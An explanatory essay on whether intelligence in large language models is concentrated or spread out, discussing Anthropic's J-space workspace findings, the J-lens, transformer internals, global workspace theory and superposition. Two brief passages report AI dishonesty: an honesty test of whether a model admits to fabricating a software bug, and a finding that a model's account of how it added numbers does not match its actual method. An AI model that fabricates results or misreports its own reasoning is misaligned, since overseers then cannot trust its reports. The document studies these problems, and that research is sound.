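# Is intelligence in large language models concentrated in a small part of the network or spread across it?

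## What the question asks and how a language model is built

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Engineers choose the network's design and training procedure, and training then sets the values of billions of numbers inside it. Nobody decides which of those numbers the network will use for grammar, storing facts or drawing inferences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, likewise notes that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Researchers therefore have to find out where a trained model's abilities lie by measuring the network as it runs, altering parts of it, and observing what further training changes.

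In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a small set of internal patterns carries a model's unspoken multi-step reasoning. They worked mostly on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each pattern is tied to a word the model could say, and the researchers call the set the J-space. Most of the model's processing does not use it. According to Anthropic's plain-language summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity and holds a few dozen concepts at a time. When the researchers deleted its most active contents at every point in a text, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero.

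The result has some outside support. Anthropic invited other researchers to review the work and published their reviews in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One reviewer, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights anyone can download. He reports that the core claims held up, but that his versions of the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, possibly because of experimenter error or because the model is weaker.

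The figure of a tenth describes a share of the variation in the numbers the network computes. It doesn't measure how much of the network computes them, so it doesn't show that a model's intelligence sits in a tenth of the network. Telling these two quantities apart requires knowing what the network's parts are.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all of today's large language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. A transformer first cuts a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a list of numbers (thousands of them, in a large model). In one run of the model, called a forward pass, the list goes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to its numbers. Researchers call the running list at each token position the residual stream. At the first layer it encodes little more than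 which token is there. After the last layer, the model multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and uses those scores to predict the next token.

Each layer has two blocks. The first is the attention block, the only place where information moves from one token position to another. It consists of many attention heads working side by side. For the position at hand, each head computes how much weight to give to that position and to each earlier one, and then brings over a transformed portion of what the residual stream holds there. The second block is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. *Tracr* (2023), a paper on hand-built transformers, writes its computation as

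MLP(x) = σ(xW₁)W₂

where x is the list of numbers coming in, W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned numbers, and σ is a simple function that, in the plainest version, replaces every negative value with zero. The values in the middle, between the two multiplications, belong to the neurons. Each neuron responds to one pattern in x, and when it responds it adds a fixed pattern of its own to the output.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for changing models from the inside, gives the update for a whole layer in two lines:

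x(middle) = x + attention(x)

x(next) = x(middle) + MLP(x(middle))

Each block adds its result to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the starting list of numbers and the output of every block so far. A researcher can therefore take one head's contribution out of the sum and see how the prediction changes. Layers also have no separate connections to later layers. Whatever layer 10 computes at some position has to reach layer 40 through the residual stream, in the same list of numbers that carries everything else.

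Nanda gives an example of the blocks working together, using the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which a model should continue with "basketball". At the position of "Jordan", the stream comes to hold the facts that the current token is "Jordan" and the previous one was "Michael". Only attention can have supplied the second fact. MLP blocks then use the combination like a database key, and add what the model has learned about the man, including "basketball" and "Chicago". The text has not yet mentioned sport at this point. To predict the word after "of", the model later retrieves "basketball" from the "Jordan" position.

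A model's weights are the entries of tables such as W₁ and W₂ and of the corresponding tables inside each attention head. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every text the model reads. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token, and these numbers are new each time. In the Jordan example, the association between the name and basketball is stored in the weights, and "basketball" appears in an activation only when the name comes up. A researcher can overwrite an activation during a single run without changing the model, whereas changing the weights changes the model for every text afterwards.

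### Directions and subspaces

Researchers usually assume that a model stores a concept such as "basketball" as a direction, meaning a pattern across many numbers that one can picture as an arrow. The concept therefore need not have a neuron or a number of its own. Barez and colleagues list this assumption among the field's core hypotheses. It has not been established, though much of the evidence on whether intelligence is concentrated depends on it.

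A toy model with activations of only three numbers is enough to show the idea. Suppose its pattern for "spider" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and its pattern for "ant" is (0.8, −0.6, 0). Both arrows have length 1 and they stand at right angles to each other. An activation that holds 5 units of spider, 1 unit of ant and 12 units of something unrelated in the third place is then

5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6, 0) + (0, 0, 12) = (3.8, 3.4, 12).

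No single entry of the activation stands for "spider". To recover the amount of "spider", we multiply each entry by the matching entry of the spider pattern and add the products: 0.6 × 3.8 + 0.8 × 3.4 + 0 × 12 = 5. A neuron computes the same sum in the first step of an MLP block, using its weights as the pattern.

All the activations you can make by adding scaled copies of the two patterns form a subspace, which here is the plane where the third number is zero. Activations in real models have thousands of dimensions, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes attention heads as working on much smaller subspaces of the stream, which may not overlap. When they don't, two heads can use the same list of numbers without interfering with each other.

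Swapping the two amounts, so that the activation holds 1 unit of spider and 5 of ant, changes it to (4.6, −2.2, 12). The third number is still 12, but any later block that looks up how many legs the animal has will receive "ant" instead of "spider".

The plane also accounts for little of this activation's size, though it holds everything the leg-counting block needs. The squares of the three numbers add up to 170, and the spider and ant parts contribute 26 of that, or about 15%. The share of variance that researchers report is calculated similarly, but over the variation among many activations.

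In a trained model, researchers have to estimate the patterns, and concept directions are generally not at right angles to each other. An exchange based on an estimated direction also moves some information that it shouldn't. Nanda expects such errors to matter more when researchers alter activations than when they only read them.

### Four things "concentrated" can mean

Gurnee and colleagues find that the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance of the activations at any layer. This figure measures only magnitude, so it doesn't settle whether the J-space has an important effect on what the model does or is just noise.

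Intelligence could be concentrated in a small set of directions through which information has to pass. Testing this requires changing the directions and seeing whether the answer changes, because magnitude alone can't settle it. Gurnee and colleagues took 90 questions that each depend on an unstated intermediate concept and split the model's representation of that concept into a part built from J-space patterns and a remainder. They then swapped one part or the other for the matching part of a different concept. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer to fit the new concept in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, even though the remainder held most of the variance.

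J-space is small in the sense that only a few of its patterns are strongly active at once, typically around 25. It has one pattern for each token in the vocabulary, which is more patterns than an activation has dimensions, and together they may span the whole activation space.

Intelligence could be concentrated in a few components, such as neurons, attention heads, layers or even single weights. Researchers usually test this by removing some components and checking what the model can no longer do. Some heads have quite specific jobs. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) lists induction heads, which support learning from examples within a prompt, successor heads, which handle ordered sequences, and iteration heads, which carry out multi-step reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues likewise identify the 1% of heads that best relay J-space patterns from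 one token to another. A well-known weakness of removal tests is that an ability can depend on a component that doesn't perform it, just as a computer needs its power lead to add but the lead does none of the arithmetic.

If a short round of further training, or one that changes few weights, brings out a skill, then most of what the skill needs was presumably already in the model. Gurnee and colleagues ran a related experiment. They trained a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, only on what it should write if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, and never on how to do the task itself. On a test of whether the model admits to having fabricated a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. This result concerns honesty rather than reasoning, and the training was narrow in its target rather than small, since it drew on ten thousand task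 prompts. Even a very small change that brought out a skill wouldn't show that the skill depends on a small part of the network, because the change might activate a large amount of existing machinery.

A model can be concentrated in one of these senses and spread out in another, and the J-space seems to be an example. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of the human brain inspired the Anthropic work, point out in their commentary that the J-space is distributed over the same neurons that carry the rest of the model's activity, whereas their theory predicted dedicated cells with long-range connections in the brain. On present evidence, silent reasoning in Claude uses few directions at a time, but those directions span many neurons. A search for individual "reasoning neurons" could therefore find nothing. The J-space would also look like a minor component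 to anyone who measured only variance.

Measurements of variance bear on the first sense, and swapping or deleting concept directions bears on the second. Removing heads, neurons or layers tests the third, and training experiments test the fourth. No one of these methods can substitute for another, and much of the apparent disagreement over where a model's abilities lie comes from comparing results across them.

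### What stands in for intelligence

These experiments measure scores on particular tasks, not intelligence in general, and the most informative tasks involve several steps of inference. A standard example is to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to work out "spider" before it can work out "8", and "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. Such questions are useful because the researcher knows which hidden step to look for and can try altering it. Gurnee and colleagues use 50 of these two-hop questions. They also run a broader set of fourteen tasks, including judging the sentiment of a text, finding answers in a passage, trivia, school mathematics, translation, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets.

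The two-hop experiments look only at what a model does silently, before it writes its answer. Models can also write out intermediate steps and read them back, which is called chain of thought. Nanda notes that this greatly increases the number of steps a model can take in sequence, and that the hardest tasks push models to use it. Some of the most impressive things current models do rely on written reasoning, so results about silent reasoning cover only part of what models can do.

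The other limit is a risk of circularity. Gurnee and colleagues call a task "automatic" if the model can still do it when the J-space is disturbed and "flexible" if it can't, and they suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as a working definition of automatic processing in a language model. They also acknowledge that they can't predict which kind an arbitrary task will be. If one then reserves the word "intelligence" for the flexible tasks, intelligence depends on the J-space by definition. Fluent writing, grammar and the recall of simple facts survive the loss of the J-space, and many people would count those as part of intelligence too. The two-hop questions carry less of this risk, because we can tell from a question's wording, before intervening on the model, that it needs a hidden step.

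## Two theories: a small shared workspace and codes spread over many neurons

Gurnee and colleagues found that a language model's silent multi-step reasoning depends on a small set of representations, while its fluent writing does not. Global workspace theory has described a similar split in the human mind since the 1980s. According to an older tradition, the knowledge in a brain or a neural network lies in patterns over very many neurons, with no neurons reserved for the important contents. The two theories grew out of different problems and contradict each other on fewer points than people often assume when they treat them as rival answers to where intelligence lies.

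### The workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in a 1988 book on consciousness. According to the overview *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, the theory addresses how a serial and very limited stream of consciousness can come out of a nervous system that is mostly unconscious, works in parallel and has enormous capacity. The term "global workspace" comes from artificial intelligence, where it meant a short-lived memory area that let many specialised programs work on one problem together. The overview credits the first such designs to the research groups of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon.

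In Baars's model, which Dehaene (2026) summarised in a lecture at the Collège de France, perception and thought rely on many specialised processors that run in parallel, such as one for recognising faces and another for spatial orientation. Only one coalition of processors at a time sends its output to a shared workspace. The workspace holds little information and broadcasts it to all the other processors.

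Ten years after Baars's book, Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, proposed how neurons might do this. Seeing a room takes no effort, though it requires far more computation than working out 37 − 9, which does take some effort. They explained this difference by suggesting that specialised circuits handle vision by themselves, while the subtraction needs circuits to cooperate in a way that no fixed wiring provides. The cooperation runs through workspace neurons, whose long output fibres reach distant parts of the cortex. These neurons sit in many brain areas rather than one central area, with a higher proportion in some, such as the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

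They illustrated the idea with a small simulated network that performed the Stroop task, in which a colour word appears in ink of a different colour. The network had four input units for the words, four for the ink colours and four output units for the spoken answers, with direct connections from inputs to outputs. The word connections were stronger, because people read words more often than they name colours, so the network could read the word without help from its workspace units. When the task changed to naming the ink, the network kept answering with the word. Its errors raised a "vigilance" signal, and workspace units began to switch on in varying patterns. After searching for about 30 trials, the network settled on a pattern that amplified the ink units and suppressed the word units, and its answers became correct.

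This simulation shows that the theory is coherent. It can't show that a network would develop a workspace by itself, because the researchers built one in. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, their commentary on the Anthropic paper, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) find the J-space so interesting partly because it emerged in training and nobody had designed it.

In the brain version, information enters the workspace suddenly. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, a study using electrodes inside the brain, gives three conditions for visual information to become conscious. Neurons in the visual cortex have to represent it explicitly. That representation has to be strong and long-lasting enough to reach a second, wider network. The combined activity then has to "ignite" into a self-sustaining state across distant brain areas. Dehaene and Naccache put this step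 at about 250 milliseconds after the stimulus. At the threshold of visibility, the same image can produce the full response on some trials and a weak, short-lived one on others. Dehaene and Naccache also hold that the human workspace can attend to only one representation at a time, which would explain why people concentrating on one thing can fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit.

The theory's claim about chains of steps matters most for language models. In *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, Dehaene and Naccache (2001) list some tasks that they think require consciousness, including holding information over time and combining operations in new ways. In *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations*, Sackur and Dehaene (2009) studied people who had to apply two operations to a number in sequence. People could apply either operation alone to a number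 they had not consciously seen, but they could not chain the two. Chaining was imperfect even for visible numbers, because the second operation initially used the original number instead of the first operation's result. A two-hop question poses the same problem, since its second step has to use the result of the first.

Several parts of the theory don't carry over to a transformer. Butlin and colleagues, in another review that Anthropic invited, divide the theory into four conditions: specialised modules that work in parallel, a workspace of limited capacity that connects them, broadcast of the workspace's contents to every module, and selection of new contents that depends on what the workspace already holds. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer has no obviously separate input processors and that its broadcast happens within one forward pass, whereas the brain uses loops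 that keep activity going. They don't claim to have found the sharp ignition seen in brains, although a later analysis suggests that J-space contents become all-or-none in the later layers.

The theory can still make testable predictions about a transformer, most of them about capacity and shared use. *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems*, an unreviewed preprint from January 2026, before the J-space results, tried to assess LLMs against the theory from their architecture alone. It names the residual stream as the candidate workspace and rates the evidence for shared access in base models as partial. It rates the evidence for a capacity limit as weak, because a transformer's design doesn't restrict the stream to a few items. If a trained model has such a limit, it must therefore come from training.

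### Why a network would write a result once

Another argument for a workspace in language models, from Nanda, doesn't rely on a comparison with the brain. Models can do several steps in a single forward pass. To work out (3 + 4) × 2 in the natural way, a model needs to hold the number 7 somewhere, although 7 appears in neither the question nor the answer. The residual stream is the only route from one layer to the next, so it must carry the 7, presumably as a direction.

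This shows that intermediate results have to be stored, but not that different circuits should store them in the same form. They might do so because a shared form requires fewer associations. Suppose that 30 different phrases can lead a model to the concept of a spider ("the animal that spins webs", the French word for it, a description of its eight eyes) and that the model has learned 20 facts about spiders. Linking every phrase directly to every fact would take 30 × 20 = 600 associations. If every phrase instead leads to one "spider" direction, and that direction links to every fact, the model needs only 30 + 20 = 50.

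The larger benefit may be in learning, because training text will contain only some of the 600 combinations and a model with direct links would fail on the rest. A model with a shared direction can learn a 31st phrase for the spider and immediately answer all 20 questions phrased that way. Gurnee and colleagues expect a workspace for essentially this reason, since many processes can read an intermediate result that the network has written only once. Nanda compares this arrangement to good software, whose parts communicate through clear interfaces.

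The shared route also has a drawback. One layer has to write "spider" before a later layer can look up the legs, and a model has a fixed number of layers. A direct link takes only one step, so it should work better for combinations that come up constantly. Nanda adds that if only one circuit produces a concept and only one other circuit uses it, there is no benefit to using the shared direction. We should therefore expect unusual combinations to go through the shared store and routine or narrow ones to bypass it. The Stroop simulation also behaved this way, but it was designed to.

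The argument doesn't explain why the shared store should line up with the model's vocabulary, as the J-space does. Nanda guesses that any direction for "basketball" would work if all the circuits writing and reading it used the same one, but that training favors the direction that makes the model say "basketball" because it is common to many texts. Training pushes towards that direction would then add up, while the somewhat arbitrary pushes from different texts would tend to cancel out. The argument also doesn't explain why the store should hold only a few concepts at a time. The theory of distributed codes is more useful for explaining that limit.

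### Codes spread over many neurons

In the 1920s the American psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats to run mazes and then removed parts of their cortex. The drop in a rat's performance depended mainly on how much cortex he had removed, and much less on which part. He spent decades looking for where the memory was stored and never found it. This result is ambiguous, because a rat can find its way by sight, touch and smell, and so may have had several memories of the maze in different places. The same ambiguity affects any experiment that removes parts of a language model and finds a gradual decline in performance.

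Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart gave the idea a precise form for artificial networks in 1986. In what they called a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many concepts. Similar concepts can then have similar patterns, so what a network learns about one transfers to the other. Losing a few units slightly degrades many concepts instead of erasing one.

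A distributed code can represent more concepts with the same number of units. Ten on/off units can represent ten concepts if each concept has its own unit, but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 if each has its own pattern. However, the code can be ambiguous when several concepts are present at once. Suppose four units represent a cat as 1100, a dog as 0011, a fish as 1010 and a bird as 0101. If patterns add up, a cat together with a dog gives 1111, and so does a fish together with a bird. A language model has to represent many concepts in one activation, so a distributed code is useful only if such mix-ups are rare.

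### How many concepts fit in one activation

An activation with 4,096 numbers has at most 4,096 directions at exact right angles to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) showed with small artificial networks that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, which the paper calls superposition. It also showed that a network can compute on concepts stored this way. For example, a network can calculate the absolute values of many numbers with fewer than two neurons per number, although the formula max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0) would ordinarily take two.

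Two random directions of length 1 usually overlap only slightly. If we turn the axes so that one of them points along the first axis, the overlap (the sum of products used earlier to read out "spider") is the first entry of the other direction. The squares of that direction's 4,096 entries add up to 1, so the average square is 1/4,096 and the typical size of the first entry is 1/√4,096 = 1/64, or about 1.6%.

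Suppose an activation holds one unit of "spider" and one unit each of 25 other concepts. Reading out "spider" gives 1 plus 25 small overlaps. Some overlaps are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel, and the typical error they add is √25 × 1/64 = 5/64, or about 8% of the signal.

The number of concepts available to the model hardly matters. Among 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, only about one of the roughly five billion pairs should overlap by more than a tenth. Even if a circuit checked all 100,000 concepts, the largest false reading would be about a third the size of a true one, so a simple threshold would separate them.

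Interference grows, however, with the number of concepts active at once. With 400 active, the typical disturbance rises to 20/64, or 31%, and the largest false reading among 100,000 candidates would exceed a true one. This interference may be part of the reason a shared store holds few concepts at a time, since each additional concept adds noise for every circuit that reads the others. In the 1998 brain model, the limit comes instead from dense connections among the workspace neurons, which let one pattern shut out the rest.

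The 8% figure is too low for a real model, because the J-space shares its activation with everything else. If 25 equally active concepts made up a tenth of an activation's squared length, the total squared length would be 250 in units where each concept counts as 1. The disturbance would then be √250/64, about 25%. A circuit that detects only "spider" could still work with that much disturbance, but one that searched the entire vocabulary would get false readings about as large as true ones.

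Trained models don't use random directions for concepts. Related concepts probably overlap more than they would by chance, and training can push apart concepts that often occur together or leave some concepts out. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) trained toy models on data with 1,000 features (individual concepts) and found that the models tended to represent more frequent features better. The lengths of the learned directions clustered around 1 and 0, so a model mostly either represented a feature fully or dropped it. Changing weight decay, a training setting that affects how large the weights grow, changed how many features the models represented. If large models behave similarly, the degree of superposition depends partly on how engineers train them.

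### Objections from the distributed side

A defender of distributed codes can object that the J-space isn't a part of the network, since it shares its neurons with everything else the model computes. Gurnee and colleagues agree with this description. In their account, a model's activations are sums of a few directions from a very large set, and the J-lens picks out the directions that correspond to vocabulary tokens, which are a minority of the set. The overlap calculation implies that deleting a J-space direction also removes a little of many other concepts, so some of the resulting damage may have nothing to do with the workspace.

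Some quantities also fit badly along a single direction. For example, 23:00 and 00:00 are an hour apart but would lie at opposite ends. Placing the hours on a circle solves this, but a circle needs two dimensions. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles, and add them by a kind of rotation. On a circle where each step of 1 turns by 36 degrees, 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Their sum is 432 degrees, which is the same position as 72 degrees, where 2 lies, and 2 is the last digit of 12.

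The J-lens has a separate direction for each token, so it would show such a shape only as a scatter of neighbouring numbers. Something like this happened when Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to silently count the characters in a 40-character line. The lens showed "forty", along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". That fits a smooth code for quantity, but it would also fit uncertainty about the count.

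Arithmetic raises a more serious objection. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many neurons that each follow a rough partial rule, rather than with a clean procedure. They describe one neuron in layer 30 that most strongly raises the scores of "5", "005" and "05", followed by other numbers such as 948 and 891. They classify it under two rules, one for results that match the pattern 005 and one for results from 4 to 6.

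Three hypothetical neurons that respond to the sum 226 + 68 show how rules like these can combine to produce an answer. One makes every number between 280 and 300 more likely, another every number that ends in 4, and the third every multiple of 3. Only 294 fits all three rules. No single neuron computes the sum, and removing any one would make the answer less certain without destroying the ability to add.

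This finding concerns a different stage of the computation from the workspace theory, so it isn't strong evidence against a workspace. The neurons' partial rules describe how the model gets 294 from 226 and 68, while the workspace theory describes what happens to 294 afterwards, if a later step has to double it. Under the brain theory, too, specialised processors work in ways that never reach the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache mention an earlier finding from Anthropic that fits this picture. When a model adds two numbers and then explains how it did so, the explanation has little to do with the method it used.

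### Where the theories conflict

In response to the objection about shared neurons, Dehaene and Naccache agree that the J-space is only a set of directions over ordinary neurons. They still think brains probably have dedicated workspace cells, because physical constraints would favour large neurons with long fibres, but they note that recent recordings from the prefrontal cortex hint at overlapping codes there too. They regard the difference between dedicated and shared neurons as one of implementation, largely irrelevant to whether a machine can process information consciously.

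The difference matters for the question of where abilities lie because it determines which experiments could find a workspace. The reply also makes the theory harder to refute, since nearly any result could seem to confirm it if any set of directions can count as a workspace. *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* sets criteria that make the theory somewhat easier to refute. A candidate workspace must have several independent sources and several independent users, and it must serve at least two different functions. Changing it must also alter more than one ability in a predictable way.

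The table below compares the predictions of the two theories. Supporters of distributed codes don't all agree on the details, so their column gives the general view.

| | Workspace theory of the brain | Distributed codes | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| What carries a concept | A pattern over special long-range neurons in many brain areas | A pattern over ordinary neurons that also carry other concepts | Yes, over the special neurons |
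| How many concepts at once | One, in the strict version | As many as interference allows | Over the number |
| How a concept becomes active | Suddenly, all or none | By degrees, though a threshold is possible | Partial |
| How a single step works | Inside a specialised processor | Through many partial contributions | None |
| How steps connect | Through the shared store | Through shared directions, or through many associations in parallel | Only if the associations run in parallel |
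| What happens when neurons are lost | Effortful tasks suffer most if workspace neurons go | Most abilities decline a little, in proportion to the damage | Yes |

The fifth row, on how steps connect, matters most for reasoning. A model might answer a two-hop question without taking two steps. Nanda gives the example of "the capital city of the country that makes champagne". The word "champagne" might activate a general sense of Frenchness, while "capital" activates something that stands for capital cities. Adding the two could point straight to Paris, without the model first identifying France and then looking up its capital. The model would process both parts in parallel, as in a purely associative distributed code, and "France" might appear in the J-space only because it resembles Paris.

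The two accounts predict different results when a researcher swaps concepts partway through the network. If the model just adds associations, replacing "Paris" with another capital should work about as well as replacing "France" with another country. If the model first identifies France, there should be a band of layers where replacing the country changes the answer but replacing the capital does little, because the model hasn't worked out the capital yet. Nanda reads the results on Claude as favouring the two-step account, since replacing the intermediate concept was clearly more effective in the relevant layers. In his own replication on Qwen, however, replacing the answer worked about as well on some prompts. He suspects his questions were too easy and used pairs, like France and Paris, whose directions are closely related.

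## How much of the internal activity can be put into words

A researcher must know which direction represents France before replacing "France" with another country inside a model. Gurnee and colleagues find such directions with a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The figure of a tenth of the variance depends on the same method, so any error in the lens also affects that figure.

### From a small change to a list of words

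A slight change to one number in a middle-layer activation passes through the remaining layers and shifts the numbers at the final layer, at the same token position and, because attention carries information forward, at later positions. For a small enough change, the effect is proportional to its size. In a model whose activations hold 4,096 numbers, each number can affect each of the 4,096 numbers at the final layer. The rates of these effects form a square table called a Jacobian.

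This table differs from one prompt to the next, because later layers treat the same activation differently in different contexts. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compute an average table for each layer:

J = average of ∂(final activation at position t′) / ∂(activation at this layer, position t)

The average runs over every starting position t, every position t′ at or after t, and 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, drawn from text that resembles the model's training data.

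Averaging over many prompts separates what a direction generally makes the model more likely to say from its effects in one context. Suppose a direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.5 per unit in all 1,000 prompts. In one prompt, which asks how many legs the animal has, it also raises the score of "eight" by 2. Judged by that prompt alone, the direction would seem to stand for "eight". Averaged over all 1,000 prompts, its effect on "eight" is only 0.002, while its effect on "spider" is still 0.5.

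The last step is to multiply the average table by the unembedding matrix W, the fixed matrix that turns a final activation into a score for every token. The product WJ has one row per token, and each row is a list of 4,096 numbers, which makes it a direction in the layer where the calculation started. This row is the token's J-lens direction. To read an activation h, researchers compute

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

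where norm is the rescaling that the model itself applies before its last step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Apart from the rescaling, a token's score is the same sum of products that recovered "spider" in the three-number example earlier. Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of the words that the activation, on average, disposes the model to say now or later.

In one test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At a token in the middle of "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers it gave "edly", the piece of text the model was about to write.

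The method requires no labelled examples, and averaging over as few as ten prompts gave better results than the older lenses. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers measured effects on the next-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the word lists.

### How the logit lens and the tuned lens differ

The older logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly to a middle-layer activation. This is the same as setting J to the identity matrix, so it assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer. The assumption works well near the end of the network but badly in earlier layers. On a two-hop question with the hidden step Mars and the answer red, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but in lower layers it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

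The tuned lens uses a separate table for each layer, but researchers fit each table so that its output matches the model's final prediction. On the Mars question it gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards and mostly skipped the planet. Nanda explains that a fitted table captures whatever tends to be present at the end when "basketball" is present in the middle, including anything that later layers work out from "basketball". A Jacobian gives different results because it measures the effect of a change too small to set off that later work, so it stays closer to what the activation holds now.

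Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these words best on all six sets. It was modestly better than the logit lens on two-hop questions and substantially better on poetry, multilingual prompts and sums with several operations. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on two of the sets. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, which is reasonable for a tool meant to find steps the model doesn't write out.

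*J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, compares the logit lens and the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appeared among the top words only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24, before words like "legs" and "claws" replaced it. A single prompt is weak evidence, but the article does show that the J-lens works outside Anthropic's own models.

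Nanda adds that most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from counting effects on future tokens. For example, "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Michael Jordan", but it may well appear later in the text.

### Why the J-space is not a subspace

There are more J-lens directions than dimensions in an activation, and in the middle layers the directions typically span the whole space. Adding them together in any amounts, positive or negative, could then produce any activation. A definition that allowed this would count all internal activity as sayable.

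Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are weighted sums of at most k J-lens directions, with no negative weights. They usually set k to 25 or less and acknowledge that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

Suppose, for example, that activations hold only two numbers, the vocabulary has three tokens with directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), and k is 1. The J-space then consists of three rays from the origin. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) each lie on a ray, but their sum (2, 2) does not. The point (−2, 0) doesn't either, because amounts can't be negative. A linear subspace would contain both (2, 2) and (−2, 0), because it contains all sums and negatives of its members.

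Researchers split an activation by finding the nearest point in the J-space, which they call the J-space component. For the activation (3, 1), the nearest point on the three rays is (3, 0), which accounts for 9/10 of the squared length and leaves a remainder of (0, 1). Real activations have too many possible combinations to check them all, so Gurnee and colleagues use an approximate search.

When k is 25, the J-space has a separate region for each possible set of 25 tokens. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁰⁰ such sets. The J-space therefore limits how many tokens can be active together but hardly limits which ones.

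### A tenth of the variance and about 25 directions

To estimate how many J-lens directions are active at once, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt each activation by adding one J-lens direction at a time. They stopped when adding another improved the match less than adding one from a control set of random directions. The count was near zero in the first third of the network. In the middle layers the median was about 25, though the count varied with the context.

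They then measured how much more of the variance those directions explained than the random control did, at five layers in the middle of the network. The difference never exceeded 10% of the variance. Subtracting the control matters because, with a large vocabulary, some directions will match an activation by chance. In 4,096 dimensions, the best 25 of 100,000 random directions would account for about 8% of a randomly chosen activation. The J-space's raw share, before subtracting the control, must therefore be somewhat higher than the published one.

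Variance also depends on squared length, which makes small components look smaller. A component with 10% of an activation's squared length is about a third as long as the rest of the activation.

Even the representation of a concept with an ordinary name lies mostly outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues recorded activations just before the model answered prompts of the form "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. A median of only 6–7% of the variance of the resulting directions lay in the J-space. The rest could be knowledge about the concept that no single word expresses, or it could be error in the lens. If the J-lens direction for a concept pointed 60 degrees away from the direction the model uses, it would capture only a quarter of that direction's squared length, and the other three quarters would be wrongly counted as unsayable.

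### What lies outside

Gurnee and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to see what the rest contains. This is a separate network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a very large learned set. Many of these directions, called features, respond to something a person can recognise. For each feature, they computed its J-lens scores for all tokens and measured how sharply the scores peaked on a few of them. A sharp peak means the feature lies close to a small number of J-lens directions.

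One feature with a very sharp peak responds to phrases such as "strictly positive" and "in the range of 0, 1". Its top tokens are "limits", "limit" and the same word in other languages, but it responds where the model isn't about to write any of them. The features with the flattest scores mostly track syntax and bookkeeping. They include one for the variable in a loop that counts down, one for the first digit of a page range in a citation, and one for section headings in academic papers.

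Only a minority of features counted as aligned with the J-space. Excluding features that merely push the model towards its next token, the share peaked at about 15%. The aligned features were active less often than average, at least in the later middle layers, but their activations were stronger.

The 15% figure depends on where the researchers set the threshold, because the peakedness score varies continuously. The researchers also warn that sparse autoencoders don't necessarily divide a model's representations at natural boundaries, so one feature may mix content that can be put into words with content that can't. Both this result and the variance figure put most of the activity outside the J-space, but both methods use the same lens to decide what counts as inside.

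Whether something enters the J-space also depends on the model's task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the same passage after one of two questions. When asked what word came next, the model continued a past-tense passage in the right tense, but "past" never appeared among the top lens words. When the model was asked when the events took place, "past" did appear as it read the passage. The model handled the tense correctly in both cases, so it must have represented it each time.

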